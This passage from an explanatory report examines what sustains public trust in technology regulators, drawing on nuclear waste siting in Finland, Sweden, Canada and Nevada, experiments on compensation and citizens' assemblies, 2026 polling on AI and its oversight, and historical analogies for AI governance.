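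| Japan's NISA, 2001 to 2012 | Its ministry did | Yes, but rarely used | No, parliament did after 2011 | Industry minister |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, since 2012 | No | Yes | Largely | Prime minister, on limited grounds |
| FDA | No | Yes | Partly, through public expert panels | President |
| FAA | Until 1996 | Yes | A separate board does | President |
| CDC | No | No | Mostly left to Congress | President |

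The case against the dual mandate is strong, but it is mainly that the mandate makes regulators less trustworthy. In Japan, promotion clearly weakened safety, and the American AEC kept quiet about its advisers' doubts. There is much weaker evidence that ending a dual mandate wins back public confidence. American confidence in nuclear power fell further after the AEC's 1974 split, and Japanese opinion is still divided 14 years after NISA closed.

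Legal protection from dismissal does not predict confidence well either. The AEC lost public confidence even though its commissioners had that protection, and the FDA was one of the most respected agencies in the world for decades even though its commissioners never did. Protection may matter only when somebody tries to interfere. At the CDC, where the law offered almost none, confidence fell soon after the dismissals, but Kennedy was also changing vaccine policy at the time, which could have lowered confidence on its own.

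Public investigation by an outside body has the best record of keeping public confidence, but its effect is also the hardest to separate from that of good results. The NTSB's investigations helped make flying safer, and people may trust air travel because planes hardly ever crash. Most passengers could not name the NTSB. Isolating the effect of public investigation would require a country with equally safe airlines but secretive investigators. Such countries are rare, possibly because secrecy makes airlines less safe.

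Safety results don't fully explain public confidence. Americans turned against new reactors for a generation after Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, but most still thought flying was safe after the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Ahmed Abdulla of Carleton University, who chaired the National Academies session, suggested that nuclear power has a harder task because people notice its risks more than its benefits. Travellers know what a plane is for and have usually landed safely many times before they hear of a crash. Britain's fertility regulator had a similar advantage when the Leeds sperm mix-up came to light in 2002, because thousands of families already had children through IVF.

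## Does giving the public a say make decisions more acceptable?

Unlike an airport or a fertility clinic, which many people living nearby will use one day, a tunnel full of spent reactor fuel directly benefits hardly anyone, and the fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Governments looking for a place to bury it have therefore had to win over the neighbours. Some let towns refuse, while others chose a site and overruled objections. The countries that let towns refuse have made far more progress. But consultation does not reliably make a decision acceptable. In experiments, people care more about whether they like the result than about how officials reached it, and ignoring the public's advice can be worse than never asking for it.

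### Towns that could say no

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 let any municipality veto a nuclear facility on its land. Posiva, a waste company owned by the country's reactor operators, studied four places and chose Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant at Olkiluoto. Its council had opposed a waste repository until the mid-1990s. In January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 in favour, and parliament approved the plan the following year.

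The Finnish government granted the repository an operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). The licence allows Posiva to bury 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, and the company expects burial to continue into the 2120s. The safety regulator must still inspect the site before any waste goes in (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Posiva has not announced a starting date.

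Sweden took longer to find a site. The reactor owners' waste company, SKB, met protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s, so in 1992 it asked municipalities to volunteer. Two northern towns let it begin studies and then held referendums. In Storuman, 71% voted no in 1995, and in Malå, 54% voted no in 1997. SKB left both. It later chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Both municipalities already had reactors. The reactor owners had promised to invest up to two billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository.

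Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in October 2020 to accept a nuclear waste repository. A court had warned two years earlier that the copper canisters might corrode, but the Swedish government approved the project in 2022. Construction began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

In 2010 Canada invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site, and 22 showed interest. By 2024 two remained, and each had negotiated terms before its residents voted. In Ignace, Ontario, 77% of the 640 people who voted were in favour, compared with 51% in South Bruce, a farming municipality in the same province. That November the national waste organisation chose a site near Ignace, with the agreement of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. The site is about 40 kilometres from the town, and another First Nation,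 Eagle Lake, went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host.

### Yucca Mountain

The United States also meant to compare sites. A 1982 law told the Department of Energy to find a nuclear waste repository, and by 1986 it had narrowed the choice to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In December 1987 Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State. Nevadans still call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill".

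Nevada could object to the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the objection. The governor objected in April 2002, and by July the House had overruled him by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada kept fighting in court, and in 2004 judges struck down the site's radiation standard because it covered 10,000 years and the National Academy of Sciences had advised a far longer period. President Obama's administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010. President Trump asked Congress three times for money to revive the project, then gave it up in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026).

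The government had spent more than $15 billion on the Yucca Mountain project. The mountain is still the only site the law allows it to consider, although Nevada's senators introduced a bill in August 2026 to rule it out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). Spent fuel sits at 80 sites around the country, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, puts the cost of court judgments against the government at $12.2 billion so far.

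| Country | Who could refuse | Main votes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipality | Eurajoki council, 20 to 7 in favour (2000) | Licensed, no waste buried yet |
| Sweden | The municipality, though the government could override it as a last resort | Storuman (1995) and Malå (1997) against; Östhammar council, 38 to 7 in favour (2020) | Under construction |
| Canada | Towns and First Nations taking part | Ignace, 77% in favour; South Bruce, 51% (both 2024) | Site chosen, awaiting federal approval |
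| United States | Nobody, once Congress had overruled Nevada | House, 306 to 117, and Senate, 60 to 39, against Nevada (2002) | Yucca Mountain abandoned, no replacement |

The government has since changed its approach. In 2012 a federal commission recommended seeking the consent of the places that would host the waste. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose five states as possible hosts for "innovation campuses", which could include waste disposal, after receiving 28 applications from 26 states (*Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). The applications are weak evidence that people are willing to take the waste, because the campuses may also bring factories, reactors and up to $50 billion of investment, and states can choose which activities to host. Governors submitted the applications, so the residents of any particular town have yet to give their view.

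### Was it the veto?

Finland and Sweden differ from Nevada in other ways too. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades, and many families there depended on the plants for work. Nevada had no reactors, and its politicians complained of having to solve other states' problem, according to Brookings' *The enduring dilemma of managing American high-level nuclear waste* (2025). The federal government had also tested nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert in the 1950s and 1960s. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Respondents' willingness to accept the repository depended on how dangerous they thought it would be for future generations and how far they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely.

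The four Swedish towns had the same national government, law and waste company, so comparing them removes some of these differences. The two without reactors refused, and the two with reactors let SKB investigate. But Ignace, a small town with no reactor, also agreed, so a community can accept the waste without being used to nuclear power. In Sweden, the veto let SKB find out which towns were willing and obliged it to leave the others alone, but it probably did not make people in Malå or Östhammar more willing.

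Local consent is also possible in the United States. Carlsbad, a mining town in New Mexico, lobbied for a deep repository for waste from weapons production, which opened in 1999. A drum burst underground in 2014 and closed it for nearly three years, but the town's leaders still support it. Carlsbad had no formal veto, so strong local demand can sometimes substitute for one. Carlsbad's is also the only one of these repositories to have survived a serious accident, because no country has yet buried spent fuel from power stations in a permanent repository.

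A veto can also stop a project. In January 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria, in north-west England, voted to continue the search for a site to bury Britain's nuclear waste deep underground. But the county council voted 7 to 3 to withdraw, and Britain still has no such site.

### The town that was offered money

Offering to pay the neighbours, which economists see as the obvious solution to such disputes, can reduce acceptance. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in central Switzerland, where the government was considering a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. Interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept one in their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, and only 24.6% said yes. The size of the offer made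 no significant difference. When interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey, in which acceptance among 206 residents fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this motivation crowding-out. A resident who accepts the waste without payment may be acting out of civic duty, because the country has to put it somewhere. Once she is offered money, she is selling something and loses the satisfaction of helping, which may have been worth more to her than the money.

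Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out the argument mathematically. The resident chooses how much support, s, to give a project so as to get the most out of

p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p(s) is the chance that the project goes ahead, b is her benefit from it, e is the harm to her and r is the payment. The term m(s, r) is her satisfaction at doing the right thing, and c(s) is the trouble she takes to support the project. A higher payment makes a little extra support more profitable, because that support raises the chance that she will be paid. It may also make the extra support less satisfying. Her support falls if the lost satisfaction outweighs the added profit.

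A payment can also put people off because they may take it as a warning. If the government offers a family thousands of dollars a year to live near something, the family may reasonably infer that it is dangerous. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of their respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk, but people may make this inference without realising it. Another weakness of the study is that the interviewers asked everybody the unpaid question first, so some people may have taken the later offer of payment as an attempt to bribe them.

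Simora and colleagues avoided the second problem by randomly dividing about 6,600 German households into groups and asking them to imagine a referendum on new overhead power lines near home. In the group with no offer, 66.8% voted yes. A second group was told that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year per household to spend on the landscape, and 65.5% voted yes, which was not significantly different. A third group was offered the money personally, and 62.6% voted yes. The two smaller personal payments lowered support by about five points, while the drop at €500 was smaller and not significant. About 37% of those who voted no took the offer as a sign of harm, and only 10% thought it was too low.

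This effect is much smaller than the Swiss one, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people in cities, who were unlikely to get a power line. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that small personal payments do not help, but it cannot separate crowding-out from the warning effect. In a randomised experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022, *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*) found that a local referendum combined with economic incentives could overcome opposition to a waste site.

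The evidence that least fits the crowding-out theory comes from the same Swiss valley. In 1994 the people of Wolfenschiessen, the village next to the proposed site, voted for it by about three to two, under a deal that included large yearly payments to the community. Eurajoki, Oskarshamn and Ignace also got money or investment. All four communities negotiated the terms collectively, and residents or their councillors voted on them. In 1993, by contrast, interviewers had offered payments to individuals who had not asked for them. A payment probably looks less like a bribe when its recipients can bargain over it and reject the whole deal.

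### Fair procedure or a welcome result?

In Tom Tyler's interviews in Chicago, people's belief in the legitimacy of the police and courts depended heavily on fair treatment. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a large number of experiments on whether fair procedure also makes people more willing to accept policy decisions. In some, people read about an invented decision, and in others they took part in a real one. Fair procedure helped, but whether people liked the outcome had by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it. The researchers concluded that governments can do little to win acceptance by changing procedures alone.

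People's judgement of a procedure also depends on its result, and those who lose tend to remember officials who had already made up their minds. Esaiasson and two other colleagues found this in a study of how people respond to politicians who listen. Listening and explaining did more for acceptance than following majority opinion, but only among citizens who believed that the politicians had paid attention, and people who disliked the decision found that very hard to believe.

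Still, no government can give everyone the result they want, so a small improvement among the losers is worth having. Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien argued in 2022 that researchers should compare people who disliked a decision that citizens helped to make with people who disliked one that politicians made alone, to see whether the first group resents it less. In their survey experiments, the losers thought the process with citizens was fairer. Both findings can be true, because a procedure may reduce people's resentment of a decision without making them like it.

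These experiments also help to explain why people accept the waste sites. A resident of Östhammar may accept the repository simply because she likes the result, since her council could have refused the project and helped to settle its terms. The veto made an outcome she hated less likely, so it did not have to persuade her to put up with one.

### People who were not in the room

Most people cannot take part in a detailed discussion of public policy, so citizens' panels and assemblies have a small group study the question on everyone's behalf. The rest of the public may or may not accept the result, and the Cambridge board of 1976 offers little evidence either way because nobody polled the city.

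In a survey experiment in Ireland, where citizens' assemblies are well known, Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova found that involving an assembly can make people who did not take part regard a decision as more legitimate. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with not using a citizens' group at all, support for the political system was higher when the government adopted the group's advice and lower when it rejected that advice. Both experiments gave participants short descriptions of a process that real voters might never hear about.

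Ireland also provides the best-known real case. Its Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, chosen to resemble the population, discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of its members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The close match suggests that the assembly fairly represented where informed opinion was heading. It doesn't show that the assembly changed anyone's mind, since Irish opinion on abortion had been moving the same way for years.

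In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, by 68% and 74%, although both had begun with a citizens' assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the wording, and campaigners for carers complained that the new text promised carers too little. In British Columbia, Canada, an assembly of 160 citizens designed a new voting system that won nearly 58% in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% it needed. Support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. An assembly's standing with the public can fade within a few years, especially if most people have forgotten it.

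Voting may do more for a decision's legitimacy than discussion. In an experiment with small groups, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam found that people who had voted directly on a decision saw it as more legitimate, while discussion made little difference. Small groups cannot reproduce a national campaign, in which voters hear misleading claims and many people don't vote. But the result fits what happened in Ireland, where the assembly prepared the question and the whole electorate decided it.

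### How consultations go wrong

A common failure is to consult the public only after officials have made the main choice. At a National Academies workshop, Seth Tuler of Worcester Polytechnic Institute said that a developer has typically chosen both the site and the type of energy before asking anyone. When an audience member asked for an example of a community that had been free to choose its own energy technology, none of the speakers could name one. In 2007 the High Court in London ruled that the British government's consultation on new nuclear power stations had been unfair and misleading. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said the ruling would change the consultation but not the policy. The government consulted again and approved new reactors in January 2008.

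Officials can reduce this problem by asking the public before they have a favourite site. Yokoyama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2023), in *Public acceptance of nuclear waste disposal sites*, found that people were more willing to accept a waste site when the search began with the whole country and geologists then narrowed the list. At the start, nobody knows whether their own town will be chosen, so everyone has a reason to want fair rules. Congress did the opposite in 1987, when it removed Texas and Washington State from the list before anyone had finished comparing the three sites.

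Public consultations can also fail by attracting an unrepresentative group. *GM Nation?* drew mainly people who already had strong views, as public meetings generally do. Choosing members by lot reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations in 2019, and about 1,750 people said they were willing to come. The organisers then picked 108 of them who matched the population on age, education, region and concern about the climate, but could not match it on willingness to give up several weekends to discuss policy.

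The most damaging failure may be to ask for advice and then discard it. President Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Its 150 members worked for nine months and produced 149 proposals. The government dropped or weakened many of them, and in February 2021 the members rated its use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Van Dijk and Lefevere measured the same reaction in Belgium, but in France it came from the participants themselves. A government would do better to say in advance what advice it won't follow.

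### What a right to refuse adds

Residents who only have a right to be heard must trust officials to take their views seriously, and those who lose usually suspect that officials did not. A town that can refuse a project needs less of that trust. SKB had to answer Östhammar's questions because the council could end the project, and public funds paid for the municipality to hire its own experts. A right to refuse also makes a town's agreement more informative. Eurajoki's vote is good evidence of local acceptance partly because Malå, in a neighbouring country with a similar law, voted no and SKB left.

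Switzerland provides the main evidence that a local veto may not be essential where a national vote is possible. After the village of Wolfenschiessen approved the repository, its canton, Nidwalden, voted against it in 1995 and against a revised plan in 2002. Parliament then removed the cantons' veto, though opponents could still force a national referendum. The waste company Nagra later chose a site at Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports that most people in the affected region would accept a repository there. However, Nagra commissioned the survey, and nobody has voted on the plan yet.

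A veto also depends on there being other possible sites. Storuman could refuse without much harm to Sweden's plans because SKB could try another town. If every town refuses, the waste stays in temporary stores, and the towns beside the reactors bear a risk they never agreed to. That is roughly the position in the United States. Lawmakers must also decide who gets the veto. In Cumbria, the nearest councils wanted to continue but the county did not, and people along the transport routes to a repository usually have no say. In South Bruce, the 51% who voted in favour would have committed the 49% who voted against.

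Consent can also outlast the people who gave it. Eurajoki's councillors had one chance to veto the repository, in 2000, and chose not to. Posiva expects to be burying fuel there in the 2120s. It must send the regulator a new safety assessment within ten years of the licence, but the council gets no second vote. A repository could hardly operate if a new council could order the canisters dug up, just as Biogen would not accept yearly permit decisions in Cambridge.

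## What do people think of AI and of those who oversee it?

A person can use a chatbot every morning, expect AI to damage society, and distrust both the company that made the chatbot and the officials who are supposed to regulate that company. Pollsters ask about all of these, but headline writers often merge the answers into "trust in AI". In late 2026 Americans use AI more than ever and think poorly of almost everyone in charge of it. People in many other countries are more trusting, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

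### More use, lower hopes

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 49% use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter use one daily. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the size of the rise is approximate, but other pollsters found the same trend. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Estimates also depend on what counts as use. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly.

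People are using AI more, but they have not become more hopeful about it. Of Pew's respondents, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. They were less gloomy about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. When asked about chatbots they use now, 30% said that using one helps their productivity and only 5% said it hurts. Many people seem to find AI useful but still fear what it will do to society.

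Americans also express more worry than hope when asked about the shorter term. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled by AP-NORC in late September said AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

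### Companies, and the people who might regulate them

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, and 45% had none at all. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, cites a November figure from Pew that 33% of adults have confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about. British opinion is similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI firms. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

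These questions are mostly about motives, which Mayer and colleagues' model of trust would class under benevolence and integrity. A person could answer "none at all" and still believe that the engineers are brilliant, so the polls give little reason to think that better products would make the companies more trusted.

Americans distrust their government on AI too. In the February Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, and 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. President Trump has favoured voluntary safeguards and letting companies oversee themselves. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in which 26% approved of his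 handling of AI. Some of that disapproval must be of Trump in general.

Yet most Americans want more regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California (USC) report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) that 76% of 2,980 people surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

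People can, without contradiction, want a regulator and doubt that the present government would supply a good one. The best evidence of whom they would prefer comes from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the left-leaning polling group Navigator Research. In October, it found that 66% wanted more regulation, including 61% of Republicans. Asked to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator's leaning could affect its choice of questions, but pollsters without that leaning have also found demand for more regulation.

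| Subject | Question | Result | Source, date and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Do you ever use AI chatbots? | 49% yes | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
| Expected benefit | Effect on society over 20 years | 16% positive, 40% negative | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
| Expected benefit | Effect on day-to-day life | 34% more good, 53% more harm | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
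| Trust in companies | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% little or none | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Trust in companies | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest | 33% | Ludwig, November 2026 |
| Trust in regulators | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
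| Trust in regulators | Which party would handle AI better? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither | Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults |

### Why trust differs between countries

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 30 countries from spring 2025. On average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, followed by Indonesia, at 76%. It was lowest in the United States, at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary. In Britain it was 39%.

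One explanation is that people answer questions about AI with their opinion of the government. Hardly anyone has seen an AI regulator at work, so respondents have little else to go on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin note that the federal government came last in Gallup's 2025 ratings of 25 American sectors, below the pharmaceutical industry. Within one country, party loyalty also shapes people's answers. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that the two parties have swapped places on the question. Ratings of the CDC shifted in the same way.

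The benefits people expect from AI probably matter too. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and in all four countries more people are excited about AI products than nervous about them. People in all four also trust their governments to regulate AI. Their hopes for AI may make them think better of the regulator, as may have happened with GM food in America. Governments in the region may also have earned that trust in other ways, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

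The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG studied trust in AI itself rather than in government. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online, asking whether they relied on AI's output when making decisions and were comfortable giving it the information it needed. These questions come close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

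Some of that gap comes from who answers online surveys. The Nigerian respondents, for example, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers still found differences between countries after they adjusted for age and education, but they could not adjust for everything. In places where criticising the government is risky, some people may also give pollsters a safe answer.

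Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost the same share as trusted their own country.

### One question, two answers

In surveys taken the same spring, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI "effectively", while Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate it "responsibly". Pew's figure included people who had only some trust.

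The same gap appears in India and Germany. In India, Ipsos found that 65% of people trusted their government, while Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% had at least some trust in their country. In Germany, the figures were 49% and about two-thirds or more. The two organisations also sampled people differently, which could explain part of the gap.

Pew's own American results suggest that the word "government" in a question substantially raises the distrust people express. In 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" on AI, and in 2026, 67% did. But when Pew asked about the country instead in 2025, only 47% expressed distrust, while 44% expressed trust. Real distrust is unlikely to have fallen by 15 points and then risen by 20, even with a change of president. Someone could quote the 67% to show that Americans distrust AI regulation, or the 2025 figures to show that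 they are evenly divided.

The format of a question can matter even more than its words. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports an autumn poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator's respondents had to choose from a list, 33% picked a new federal agency, which came second. Voters can approve of an agency when it is the only option mentioned and still prefer independent experts.

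Support for regulation also depends on the tradeoff a question describes. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly accepted slower development in exchange for safety standards. But when Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting industries through regulation, 58% chose the advances and 41% the regulation. Few people think of losing a cancer treatment when they agree to slow AI down, and "protecting industries" is a much less attractive purpose than safety.

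### A billion users and 41 ballot measures

More than a billion people now use AI, which shows wide acceptance but not necessarily trust, since many of them did not really choose to use it. In the February Pew survey, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Some people use AI because their employers expect it. British shoppers also accepted GM soya without really choosing it, and their acceptance did not last.

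Navigator found that 40% of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about it, compared with 11% of those who rarely or never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or hopeful people may be more likely to use it. Differences by age are evidence against the idea that use simply reassures people. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but 48% of under-30s expect AI to harm society, the highest share of any age group. Daily users are also dissatisfied with current rules, and 73% of them in the USC survey said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

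On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states. Political Wire reported this count, which CNBC compiled, in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

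These votes are strong evidence about the people who would live near a data centre. Unlike people answering a telephone poll, voters had to turn out, answered in secret and could expect their answer to have consequences. The companies did badly on the test of whether those who bear the burden accept it, which fits the surveys. In October, 71% of people told the USC researchers that they did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government.

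The votes are much weaker evidence about AI. Opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which could equally be objections to a steelworks. National surveys find different concerns. When Navigator asked for people's two main concerns about AI, the leading answers were safety and security, the economy, and effects on society such as fake content. A resident could vote against a local data centre and still use a chatbot hosted in another state, just as many Americans accept nuclear power but do not want a plant nearby.

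The 41 places were also not a fair sample of the country, because a local measure usually reaches the ballot where somebody is already angry. Still, opposition that starts with electricity prices can obstruct AI, because companies need data centers to train larger models.

### How firm are these views?

Americans' wish for stricter control of AI looks fairly firm. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was moving too fast, and in September 64% of AP-NORC's said the same. Quinnipiac ran its September poll after public warnings about rogue AI agents, yet the share expecting more harm than good had hardly changed since March. Support for more regulation also extends across parties, generations and levels of AI use, which makes it less likely to collapse if one party changes its position.

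Opinions about particular people and bodies are much less settled. In a poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg. A 2025 survey covering all 50 states found that 41% of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, but more than a third were not sure. People who can't say whether the rules will be too strict probably have no firm view of who should write them.

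General feelings about AI can also change within a year or two. Gallup found that American attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Until recently few voters cared enough about AI for politicians to worry. In December 2025 only 7% of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the share was 21%, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation at 61%. As more people pay attention, more of them will probably settle on a view, and settled views are hard to shift, as they were on GM food. Many people are still undecided. In the February Pew survey, 31% expected AI to do society as much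 good as harm and another 13% were not sure. A serious AI accident soon would be most likely to change the opinions of these people.

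## How far can lessons from earlier technologies be applied to AI?

People who design oversight for AI often borrow from nuclear power, genetic engineering or aviation. These comparisons are more useful as warnings than as models, because several methods that kept public consent in the past depended on conditions that AI lacks, such as having a physical object to lock up or years to debate.

### Which technologies scholars compare with AI

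Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI. These works cover the technology's early years, rivalry between states, international agencies and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two are not closely alike.

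The comparison with nuclear weapons provides concepts for AI policy. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to gain dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The comparison also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Finally, the comparison makes bold ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

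Hatz looked only for works that drew advice from nuclear history, so Hatz was unlikely to conclude that the comparison with AI is useless. None of the review's four topics is public consent. Most of this literature is about how governments can control a dangerous technology, which they can do without their citizens' agreement.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that the best way to govern AI depends on how the technology develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance is the best model. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous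 but cheap to build, the study suggests borrowing from genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on shared norms, and warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption.

That attempt began in the 1970s, when academics invented methods that let anyone send coded messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to stop the research, then met with universities in 1979 and agreed on limited security reviews. But officials did not keep up the talks, companies felt shut out, and for about two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreigners obtained it anyway. American firms lost sales, and manufacturers built weak "export-grade" versions into their products, leaving security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer also blames the dispute for a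 lasting loss of trust in the agency.

Vermeer's account of genetic engineering is less useful on trust. It presents Asilomar as a widely recognised success and leaves out the Cambridge dispute. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, treats that dispute as the important part of the story. It draws three principles for researchers who want to help govern AI: policing themselves is not enough, people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and reviews must be repeated as the technology and its uses change.

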